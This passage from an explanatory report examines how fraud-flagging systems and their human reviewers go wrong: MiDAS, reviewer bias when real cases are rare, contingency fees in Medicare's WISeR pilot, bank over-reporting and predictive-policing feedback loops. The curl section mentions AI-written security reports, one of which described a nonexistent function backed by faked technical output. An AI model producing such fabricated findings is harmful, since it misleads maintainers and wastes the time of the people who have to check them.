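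The parties settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Many victims got nothing. An earlier ruling had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, and only 3,206 of the 8,205 eligible people filed claims, as MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reported. Two of the contractors settled a separate case for $180,000 in total.

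Human review didn't prevent harm when the agency acted on flags before staff had checked them. MiDAS later flagged 340,000 claims, and the state assigned 600 workers to review them, with 200 more in training, according to Deadline Detroit. That was over 500 claims per trained worker, and claimants went without benefits while they waited. "We cast a wide net," said the official in charge, who admitted that many of the claims were legitimate. The agency replaced its old computer system in November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the state wants to automate routine tasks so that staff can give more attention to complex claims.

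### When real cases are rare

When few of the flags in a queue are real cases, reviewers can become either more or less likely to judge a flag real. Experiments have found both effects.

Reviewers may start to miss real cases when most flags are false. In one experiment, people searched simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives, and they missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) explains that the searchers had mainly become less willing to call an ambiguous object a weapon. Alert fatigue, the tendency to overlook real alerts after many false ones, may therefore involve more than tiredness. A reviewer can look carefully and still dismiss a real case because nearly all the earlier flags were false. This is a serious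 risk at the loosest cut-off in the worked example, where only 4.6% of flags are right.

Reviewers may also do the reverse and widen the category. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for some students, but for the others it fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

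The same thing happened with less trivial judgements. Another 48 students looked at 800 computer-generated faces and decided whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threats. In a third task, people acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. When unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

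The students widened the category even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common, and even when the instructions asked them to judge each colour consistently. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent people seems to have reduced this widening, by about 30% on the researchers' statistical measure, but didn't eliminate it.

Lyu and colleagues had 51 people judge the colour of dots online, once with feedback after every answer and once without, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, and fewer when they did. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the shift came from their cut-off for calling a dot blue.

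The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say no and compensate by saying yes more, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms. Many benefit caseworkers are probably closer to the first group, because they seldom learn whether a claimant they rejected was dishonest. If an operator trains its model on caseworkers' decisions, as DWP does, the model will learn the wider category too.

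The evidence for widening is good but not conclusive. Lyu and colleagues reproduced the effect, although Levari was one of them. Clearer Thinking failed to replicate a related study on body image, probably because its version showed too few of the images most likely to produce the effect. In March 2026, a researcher wrote on FORRT, a site where researchers request replications, that the original data gave the published result for the dots but that a student's new online version had failed. None of these experiments tested fraud investigators, who work from legal definitions and can gather more evidence.

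It is also unclear whether language models widen categories in this way. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* argues that AI models should show the effect if researchers want to treat them as theories of human thinking. A model that reads each claim in a separate conversation can't be influenced by earlier claims, but one that reads 500 claims in a single conversation might be. An operator could test this by placing the same ambiguous claims after a batch with many frauds and after a batch with few.

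### A simulation of food-assistance reviews

The benefit of a correct flag also depends on the reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose overpayments and underpayments total 6% or more of benefits will have to cover part of the programme's cost. The flags target payment errors, whether or not anyone was dishonest, and a reviewer checks the case before any money goes out.

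The simulation used official records of errors from 48 states and the District of Columbia. It compared three ways to direct reviewers:

- With risk scores alone, reviewers start with the cases most likely to contain an error and search chosen parts of each, such as earned income. Each part takes ten minutes, and the search corrects its errors half the time.
- With AI flags alone, a language model points to specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Checking a flag takes five minutes.
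- With combined review, staff check all the AI flags first and then search the unflagged cases, in both stages starting with the riskiest.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged. The AI couldn't find income that a claimant had never mentioned.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below the limit, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where combined review and risk scores alone both succeeded, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. The next table shows how the number of successful jurisdictions depends on the reviewers and the AI.

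| Assumption | AI flags alone | Combined review |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 19 | 26 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of real errors flagged | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct 100% | 21 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% | 21 | 27 |

In the main version, reviewers correct only 64% of visible errors, because the AI flags 80% and they correct 80% of those. Careless reviewers weaken combined review more than a weaker AI does, because staff may still find an error in the later search if the AI misses every error in a case, but nobody looks at a case again after a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag. Allowing staff to search the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, though it generally cost more.

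These results depend heavily on the assumed precision. Reviewers spend about eight minutes per corrected error at 80% precision, but would spend about 45 minutes at the 13.9% in the worked example. The simulation also assumes that reviewers never confirm a false flag, which is what went wrong in Michigan. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the AI's real performance is unknown and that false flags could delay benefits or lead to burdensome requests for documents. The study makes a good case for a trial, which should count wrongful confirmations as well as corrected errors.

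### Comparing review designs

Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a decision is meant to prevent deference. The reviewer then sees the score and may revise the decision. If the operator keeps both decisions, it can check how often the score changed them and whether the changes were right. DWP goes further and never shows its staff the score, so they can't use the information it contains. Hiding also can't work for flags like those in the SNAP simulation, which save time by showing the reviewer where to look.

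Hiding the score achieves little if every case in the queue is flagged, because reviewers will know that the model flagged them all. DWP therefore also mixes in unflagged cases. Its figures compare flagged cases with random ones, so they don't show how much either step improves reviewers' decisions.

A mixed queue can also expose reviewers who confirm too much. Suppose the operator in the worked example adds 575 unflagged claims to the 5,750 flagged ones, which increases the workload by a tenth. Only about one of the 575 should be fraudulent. If reviewers confirm 50 of them as fraud, nearly all of those decisions are wrong, and the reviewers are probably making the same mistake with flagged claims. The unflagged claims can also help to measure what the model misses. However, adding them makes real cases even rarer in the queue, which could lead reviewers to miss more of them or to broaden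 what they count as fraud.

In a laboratory test, a fixed written definition did not reliably stop people from widening a category. Lyu and colleagues gave 48 people written descriptions and examples of two kinds of shape, one rounded and one bumpy. People who started without feedback still widened the rounded category when rounded shapes became rare. Those who had received feedback first did not widen it afterwards, so training with known answers may help. A legal definition could work better than a description of a shape if it lists facts that the agency must prove. To check for widening, an operator can give reviewers the same old cases every few months and see whether they confirm more of them.

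Requiring reviewers to state a reason before confirming a flag has mostly been proposed rather than tried, at least in fraud review. It would help only if the reason had to name evidence. Reviewers could have confirmed most of MiDAS's mistakes by writing "income doesn't match", but not if they had needed to write something like "earned $300 in the week of 4 May, according to the employer". Michigan's law on weekly wages comes close to such a requirement, but the state introduced it alongside other reforms, so its separate effect is hard to measure. Requiring a reason only for confirmations also makes it easier to dismiss a flag than to confirm it. That is sensible when a confirmation leads to a heavy penalty, but risky when a dismissal could leave someone free to carry out an attack.

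A minimum time per case is also mainly a proposal in this field. It would rule out the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in the Lavender investigation. The SNAP simulation can't show whether extra time improves decisions, because it varied the minutes per flag but kept the reviewers' success rate the same. Checking 5,750 flags takes about 32 hours at 20 seconds each and 958 hours at ten minutes each. A reviewer can also let the minimum time pass without examining the case. An operator would probably do better to require particular steps, starting with a call to the claimant.

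## Paying and judging those who run the system

Even careful reviewers may confirm too many flags if their employer is paid for each one. Agencies often pay a contractor a share of the money its flags save, which costs the agency little up front and gives the contractor a reason to search hard. This arrangement also rewards wrong flags, unless people often get them reversed or each reversal costs the contractor a lot.

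### What a wrong flag earns

Suppose a contractor flags a claim worth V, the agency refuses to pay it, and the contractor receives a share s of V as its fee. If the claim was honest, there is a chance r that the claimant gets the refusal reversed. The contractor then returns the fee and pays a penalty k. On average, a wrong flag earns it:

(1 − r) × sV − r × k

So a wrong flag pays unless:

k > sV × (1 − r) / r

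If a contractor earns a 10% fee (£100) for flagging a £1,000 claim, and a wrong flag has a 20% chance of being reversed, taking back the fee after each reversal still leaves the contractor an average of £80 per wrong flag. Wrong flags lose the contractor money on average only if each reversal also carries a penalty of more than £400, four times the fee.

| Chance of reversal | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
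|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even penalty, as a multiple of the fee | 19 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The chance of reversal depends on how many people appeal as well as how many win. If a quarter of wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, r is 20%. Anything that discourages appeals, such as sending letters to old addresses, as Michigan did, would make wrong flags more profitable for a contractor paid this way.

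The next table shows what the contractor would earn in the worked example if every claim were worth £1,000, claimants overturned a fifth of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, and reviewing cost nothing.

| Cut-off | Flags | No penalty | £400 penalty | £420 penalty | £500 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 697 | £63,760 | £40,000 | £38,812 | £34,060 |
| Stricter | 1,590 | £139,200 | £60,000 | £56,040 | £40,200 |
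| Original | 5,750 | £476,000 | £80,000 | £60,200 | −£19,000 |
| Looser | 10,800 | £882,000 | £90,000 | £50,400 | −£108,000 |
| Looser still | 20,750 | £1,679,000 | £95,000 | £15,800 | −£301,000 |

With no penalty, the contractor earns most at the loosest cut-off. The agency's accounts would then show savings of about £16.8 million, so both sides could call the contract a success. But less than £1 million of that is fraud, and the rest is money the agency owes to honest claimants.

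With a £400 penalty, the contractor only breaks even on wrong flags. It still gains from the few extra frauds it finds, so it prefers to flag more. At £420 the original cut-off becomes its best choice, and at £500 the stricter one does.

That is a narrow range, and the right penalty depends heavily on r. If claimants overturned 15% of wrong flags instead of 20%, a £420 penalty would leave the contractor £22 better off for each wrong flag. If they overturned 25%, the contractor would switch to the strictest cut-off. Agencies rarely know r this precisely, because they would have to know how many wrong flags nobody contested.

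### How WISeR pays its contractors

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, began paying AI companies a fee of this kind in January 2026. The pilot programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers about a dozen services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

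Doctors can request approval before treatment (prior authorization). If they don't, Medicare holds the claim until someone reviews it. In each state, one technology company makes both kinds of decision, using AI and human clinicians. A flag leads to a refusal, and the company is looking for treatments that Medicare's rules don't cover.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the fee for each refused request at:

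average cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average cost is what Medicare recently paid in that state for a visit that included the service, excluding the patient's share. For a claim reviewed after treatment, CMS instead uses what Medicare would have paid for the refused services on that claim, again excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so that companies are not paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100% for a company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for 60–84%, and 90% for anything lower.

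If a service costs $1,000 and the discount is 10%, a refusal earns the company $225, or $202.50 if it has the worst possible quality score. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) reports that the average price of a nerve stimulator service was $17,200 in 2024, so refusing one would earn up to $4,300 before the discount.

The company loses its fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling the fees, though it may advance half of what it expects to owe. If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the fee, CMS recovers it.

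The formula has no fixed penalty for each reversal, so k is zero unless CMS takes further action. If 20% of wrong refusals are reversed, a $225 fee for a wrong refusal is worth $180 on average. The quality multiplier reduces all of a company's fees at once, but only slightly. After a 10% cut, a company still earns more if wrong refusals that nobody overturns increase its paid refusals by more than 11%. For a 5% cut, the threshold is just over 5%.

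The actual value of r is unknown. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician each time, which should raise it. But a formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim (DLA Piper, *CMS launches WISeR Model*, 2026). This should lower r, because few patients will want to risk the bill. If the patient gives up, the company keeps the fee. By the guide's criteria, it also keeps the fee if the doctor waits more than 120 days and then wins approval with a new request.

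The exemption rules give the company another reason to refuse requests. A doctor who makes at least ten requests and has 90% of them approved can skip the reviews, and the company then earns nothing from that doctor's requests. By refusing two requests out of ten instead of one, the company can keep the doctor in the programme. It gains little from any one doctor, but CMS could check whether approval rates bunch just below 90%.

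### The case for WISeR and the case against

It is reasonable to check these services. KFF found that Medicare's spending on them rose from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024, and that several cases of fraud had involved skin substitutes. KFF also calls prior authorization one of the few tools insurers have to control how much care people use.

However, skin substitutes made up 83% of the 2024 spending, and spending on them grew mainly because prices rose. CMS has since cut its payment rates for them nationwide and expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90% in 2026. If spending on WISeR services falls sharply, the companies' refusals will account for little of the drop.

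CMS says the fee discourages wrong refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician reviews every refusal, and CMS regularly audits the companies' decisions. A company earns at most one fee per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits, and pays for every extra review itself. A company that performs badly can lose its payments or its place in the programme.

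The cost of extra reviews can discourage wrong refusals of cheap services. If a wrong refusal leads to two further reviews at $100 each, they use up most of a $225 fee. The deterrent is much weaker for a refusal worth $4,000. Losing the contract would be a serious penalty for any company, but the threat works only if CMS is willing to replace a company that handles a whole state's requests.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the programme. It argues that WISeR gives companies a financial incentive to deny care, and that quality cuts of 5–10% are a weak safeguard. The *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's guide, notes that laws on prior authorization generally restrict pay that depends on the decision. Medicare instead reimburses its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson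 in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

### What happened in the first year

In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians had reviewed the rest. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes these figures to Washington Post Intelligence. The physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed the first stage. In their judgement, the first stage was right to hold back only about 42% of those requests.

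That may be acceptable if the second look is quick, and Cohere told Texas Medicine Today that it approves most online requests in real time (*WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*). The final approval rate of 84% is lower than in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, where it often exceeds 90%. But Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) warns that rates vary between services and that the Texas figures cover a short period in one state. CMS chose services where it suspected waste, so even a perfect reviewer would probably refuse more requests.

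Other states had more trouble. The records EFF obtained show that two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions" and sent warnings to three other companies. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter had sent no letters.

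Financial incentives don't explain everything that went wrong in the early months. In Ohio, Innovaccer, a company paid for refusals, told CMS shortly before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was. Much of the harm that doctors reported came from delays. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS wanted answers within three. In a CMS feedback survey cited by EFF, doctors described patients in severe pain who had waited weeks. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) also reported complaints about red tape from doctors and patients.

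The first study of the programme's effects appeared in JAMA, a medical journal, in October, and is summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and use of the other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out didn't fall significantly, which suggests that WISeR caused the drop. For injections, the drop shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

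The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the care they missed. CMS also doesn't pay the company for the fall, so the company earns nothing when a doctor stops offering a treatment to avoid the paperwork. But if the company refuses a request and Medicare pays for a different treatment instead, the company still earns a share of the refused treatment's full cost.

WISeR's political future is uncertain. In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, decided that the notice creating the programme was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress (GAO, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). Democrats then tried to repeal the rule, but the Senate defeated the attempt in July in a party-line vote (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026). Hanson gives the vote as 46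 to 50.

Some Republicans also oppose WISeR. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for it. The bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead expires on 11 December 2026. Its replacement could end the programme, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that EFF's lawsuit is still producing documents, including more than 800 pages released in October.

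### Medicare's earlier bounty hunters

Medicare has paid for refusals before, by giving auditors a share of whatever they recovered. DLA Piper says those audits caused a large backlog of appeals and warns that WISeR could cause another.

Those auditors were the recovery audit contractors, private firms that began checking paid Medicare claims nationwide in about 2010. They kept roughly 9% to 12.5% of most sums they corrected and had to return the fee if a hospital or doctor won an appeal. They also earned fees for finding underpayments, but underpayments made up less than 3% of the money they corrected in 2013.

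The health department's inspector general reported in 2013 that hospitals and doctors had appealed only about 6% of the overpayments the auditors found in 2010 and 2011, and had won about 44% of those appeals. So fewer than 3% of all findings were overturned. Nearly all the findings may have been right, or appealing may have been too much trouble. If one finding in five was wrong, and only wrong ones were overturned, then r, the share of wrong findings overturned, was about 13%. A penalty would have had to be more than six times the fee to deter wrong findings, and there was no such penalty. By 2015 more than 800,000 Medicare appeals, from these audits and other sources, were waiting for a judge.

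CMS announced reforms at the end of 2014 and put them into the next round of contracts:

| Reform | Effect on the auditor's sum |
|---|---|
| No fee until the second level of appeal is over | The auditor can't profit early from a weak case, but still keeps the fee if nobody appeals |
| At least 95% accuracy, and under 10% of findings overturned at the first appeal | Too many wrong findings can cost the auditor work, which acts as a penalty |
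| Limits on requests for medical records, adjusted to each provider's record of errors | The auditor can't search everyone, and has a reason to choose promising cases |

The accuracy requirement is probably the most useful of the three, because it doesn't depend on anyone appealing. The limit on overturned findings is easier to meet if providers are too busy to contest them.

The effect of the reforms is hard to judge, but taking one disputed kind of case away from the auditors probably did more than changing how they were paid. The auditors' corrections fell from about $3.75 billion in 2013 to under $500 million in 2015, before the new contracts, mainly because CMS had stopped the auditors from challenging most short hospital stays. Those stays had been their largest source of income and of disputes. CMS also offered hospitals 68% of the disputed money to drop their appeals, and a court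 later ordered the department to clear the backlog.

WISeR keeps the clawback and delays payment, but its rate of 25% is at least double what the recovery auditors usually received. Most of its refusals also come before treatment, so a wrong one can leave the patient without care, whereas a recovery auditor's mistake usually cost a hospital money for treatment the patient had already had.

### curl's bug bounty

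Paying only for correct flags may not solve the problem. The team behind the data-transfer tool curl, who later checked the Mythos scan, did this for years. They paid from $500 for a minor security flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and nothing for a wrong report.

This worked while a report took effort to write. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that one report in six used to describe a real security flaw (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). By early 2026, after a flood of AI-written reports, it was one in 20 or 30. One report described an attack on a function that didn't exist in curl, with faked technical output to support it.

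Sending a report is worthwhile for a reporter if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the bounty, exceeds the cost of writing it. If AI reduces that cost to $1, a $500 bounty makes it worthwhile to send any report with more than a 0.2% chance of being right. At that threshold, about 499 of every 500 reports would be wrong, and the curl team would have to check them.

The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026, after Stenberg had tried several other remedies. He used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banned users could return with new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat.

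By April, the share of reports confirmed as security flaws was back to 15–16% (Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Many of the others described real bugs that weren't security flaws.

| | Bounty | Share of reports confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood of AI reports | Yes | about 1 in 6 |
| 2025 and early 2026 | Yes | under 5% |
| April 2026 | No | 15–16% |

AI models became much better at finding bugs during those months, so the end of the bounty may not be what improved the reports. Nearly all the reports in April still showed signs of AI use, so people hadn't gone back to writing them by hand. Developers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trends, which curl's decision can hardly explain. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The project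 had also changed its reporting platform twice before the reports improved.

One project in Brockmeier's account had never offered a bounty, yet its security reports rose by 600%, so money is evidently not the only reason people send them. Ending the bounty may have helped by driving away people who only wanted money, but a fair test would need a comparison with similar projects that kept their bounties and used the same reporting platform.

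The higher precision didn't reduce the team's work either, because reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. In 2025, at least 95 of every 100 reports were not security flaws. In spring 2026, about 200 reports arrived in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and about 169 of them were not security flaws.

A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the project accepts it. A reporter would then break even at a 50% chance of being right. With the old minimum bounty of $500, the same charge would lower the break-even chance to 2%. The charge works like the penalty k, with the advantage that the project collects it before checking the report. But it might deter an expert who would have reported a serious flaw for free.

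### Banks that report too much

Banks aren't paid for flagging suspicious customers, but they can face large fines for failing to flag one. US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering or certain other crimes. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its controls, including failures to report suspicious activity.

A bank that wrongly reports a customer loses almost nothing beyond staff time. US law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer. Customers can't contest reports they don't know about, so reports are almost never reversed, and a penalty for reversed reports would have almost no effect.

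Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, worked out the consequences in an economic model. The bank can see how suspicious a transaction looks, but the government can't. The government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate, and fines the bank for any unreported laundering that comes to light. With no fine, the bank doesn't bother to report. With a moderate fine, it reports the most suspicious transactions. As the fine rises, it also reports less suspicious ones. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports everything, and the government knows no more about where to look than if the bank had reported nothing.

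The worked example can show this with invented costs, if we treat its 100,000 claims as bank transactions and the frauds as money laundering. The bank reports a transaction if:

chance of laundering × chance that the government later discovers it × fine > cost of reporting

Suppose a report costs $100, the government discovers 1% of unreported laundering, and the fine is $250,000. The bank should then report anything with more than a 4% chance of being laundering. This threshold roughly matches the original cut-off and produces 5,750 reports. If the fine rises to $2.5 million, the threshold falls to 0.4% and the bank sends 20,750 reports.

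Suppose investigators have time for 1,000 reports and can't tell which are the strongest. They would find about 139 cases of laundering under the smaller fine and 46 under the larger one, even though the bank reports 150 more cases under the larger fine. Takáts proposed lowering the fines or charging banks for each report. In the example, a charge of $900 would bring the threshold back to 4%.

The model leaves out some uses of a large number of reports. Investigators can search the database for a name they already have, and a weak report may become useful years later. Banks could also state how strong their suspicion is in each report, which would let investigators rank the reports, though a bank that fears being fined may describe every case as serious.

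Takáts noted that US banks sent more reports as fines rose, while money-laundering prosecutions fell. That fits the model but could have other causes, such as changes in prosecutors' priorities after 2001. US institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, more than twice as many as a decade earlier. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on only 4% of its reports. That figure understates how often reports are used, because investigators can read a report without contacting the bank.

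In October 2025, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and the banking regulators tried to reduce defensive paperwork. They told banks that they don't have to record why they decided against reporting a customer, and that a transaction just under the $10,000 limit for automatic cash reports isn't suspicious by itself. Banks therefore have less work to do when they don't report a harmless customer. But the fine for missing a guilty one hasn't changed, so a cautious bank may keep filing as many reports as before. OpenAI faces milder pressure to over-report after being blamed for the Tumbler Ridge case.

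### Paying for accuracy

An agency could avoid rewarding flags by paying a flat fee for each case reviewed, whatever the decision, much as Medicare pays its regional contractors for their costs. The contractor would then have no financial reason to prefer a refusal. But it would have no financial reason to look carefully either, and it would earn more by rushing, so the agency would have to judge the quality of the work separately.

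The agency could also base the contractor's pay on a random audit. Suppose it wants each correct flag to earn the contractor £100 and each wrong one to cost it £4, so that flagging becomes profitable on average once the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold of just under 4%. If the agency rechecks a random 5% of flags, it can pay £2,000 for each correct flag in the sample and charge £80 for each wrong one. The contractor's pay is then the same on average as if every flag were checked, and it no longer depends on whether claimants appeal.

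At the original cut-off, this would take about 288 checks, around 40 of which would confirm fraud. The contractor's income would vary by chance, so a small firm might want a fixed fee as well. The agency's auditors would also need to be independent of the contractor and, unlike many of Michigan's investigators, able to recognise a wrong flag.

Public servants don't receive contingency fees, but managers can create a similar incentive by judging them on the number of frauds they confirm. The incentive is the same if a confirmed case helps someone get promoted and a reversal two years later goes to a different department. Reporting each reversal to the person who made the decision would be an easy first step. But if reversals are the only measure of their work, caseworkers will confirm too few cases.

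## Checking whether the system finds anything real, and when to stop it

Rechecking a random sample of flags shows how many are right, but it can't show how much the system misses, because the sample leaves out every unflagged case. In the worked example, staff investigate 5,750 flagged claims and confirm 800 frauds. If they never check the other 94,250 claims, the model will have flagged every fraud on record, so its recall will appear to be 100% when it is actually 80%. A model with a recall of 10% would also appear to have 100%.

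Those records then become training data. The next model learns from 800 frauds of the kinds the old model could already find, and from 200 missed frauds labelled as honest. If the old model gives low scores to claims involving a new kind of fraud, the new model will learn that such claims are honest.

### How police records confirm themselves

The best-known studies of this problem are about predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen and police send extra patrols there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined the possible effects of using it for drug crime in Oakland, California.

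They first needed an estimate of drug use that didn't come from the police, so they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics to estimate how many people used drugs in each area. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were not. Areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents were largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

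Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor, on the police records to see which places it would have picked for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It mostly picked places that were already over-represented in the records. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

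Finally, they simulated the feedback by raising the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, then feeding the new records back in. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had picked, though actual drug use hadn't changed.

The simulation doesn't describe a real deployment. PredPol told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it doesn't predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In field experiments in Los Angeles, the ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between patrols that followed an algorithm's predictions and control patrols. This suggests that the algorithm didn't add bias, but the control patrols could themselves have been biased.

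### A model of the loop, and a correction

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an imaginary urn of coloured balls to prove how such a loop can arise. In the model, one officer covers two areas, A and B.

1. The urn starts with red balls for area A and black balls for area B, which represent past crime records.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area.
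3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

If both areas have the same crime rate, this process never reveals it, because the split of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, all the patrols eventually go to B, although a split in proportion to crime would send only 52% there.

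The shift towards B can be very slow. By a rough calculation, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would need nearly 800 years of daily patrols, with average luck, before B's share reached even two-thirds. For areas this similar, the lasting effect of early luck is the more practical worry. The loop runs faster when crime rates differ more and officers find more crime. In a simulation with Oakland figures, the right split between two busy areas was 57% to 43%, but within 1,000 simulated days the split was moving towards 100% for the busier one.

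That simulation also gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round, so that old records faded, but this did not stop the loop. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from places that get more patrols. Suppose officers spend 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and find a crime on 10% of days in both. The records show 90 crimes in A and ten in B. If the police drop 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, nine remain from each, which matches the equal crime rates. When the researchers filtered records this way before giving them to PredPol's algorithm, its predictions fluctuated around the right split. Police could also keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

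The correction assumes that officers who visit an area record crime there at its true rate. If they ignore an offence in one area but make arrests for the same offence in another, the corrected records will still be wrong, and the researchers accept that their solution might fail. They also studied only two areas.

Reweighting also requires every area to have some chance of a patrol, which is a harder limit for fraud detection. An operator with a fixed cut-off checks all the claims above it and none below, so it has no records of the lower-scoring claims to reweight. It has to collect some, most simply by checking a random sample of claims below the cut-off.

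### What a random check sample can show

If the operator in the worked example investigated 1,000 of the 100,000 claims, chosen at random, it would expect to find about ten frauds. If it finds exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the full set of claims could contain between 480 and 1,830 frauds. Staff have already confirmed 800 through flags, so the model's recall could be anywhere from 44% to nearly 100%.

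Sampling only unflagged claims gives a better estimate of recall for the same effort, because the operator already knows about the flagged ones.

| Random sample | Frauds found | Likely range of missed frauds | Likely range of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of all claims | 10 | 0–1,030 | 44–100% |
| 1,000 unflagged claims | 2 | 23–680 | 54–97% |
| 10,000 unflagged claims | 21 | 120–300 | 73–87% |

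The last row is precise enough to be useful, but it would take about 1,670 hours at ten minutes a claim, compared with 958 hours to check all the flags. An operator could spread that work over several years. It could also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where the missed frauds are concentrated. In the worked example, 100 of the 200 missed frauds are among the 5,050 claims just below the cut-off.

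Staff have to investigate the sampled claims as thoroughly as flagged ones, ideally without knowing which are which. Even then, the sample measures only the fraud that investigations can uncover. If a fraud ring's forged tenancy agreements fool every caseworker, the sample will miss that fraud too.

A random sample also shows what chance would find, and an operator needs that baseline to claim that its flags are better than chance. But a single comparison for all flags can hide weak ones. At the loosest cut-off in the worked example, flagged claims are 4.6 times as likely to be fraudulent as random ones, although the 15,000 marginal flags are no better than chance. Reporting the results by score band reveals this.

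| Score band | Claims | Frauds | Band compared with chance | All flags so far compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 697 | 400 | 57 times | 57 times |
| Second | 893 | 200 | 22 times | 38 times |
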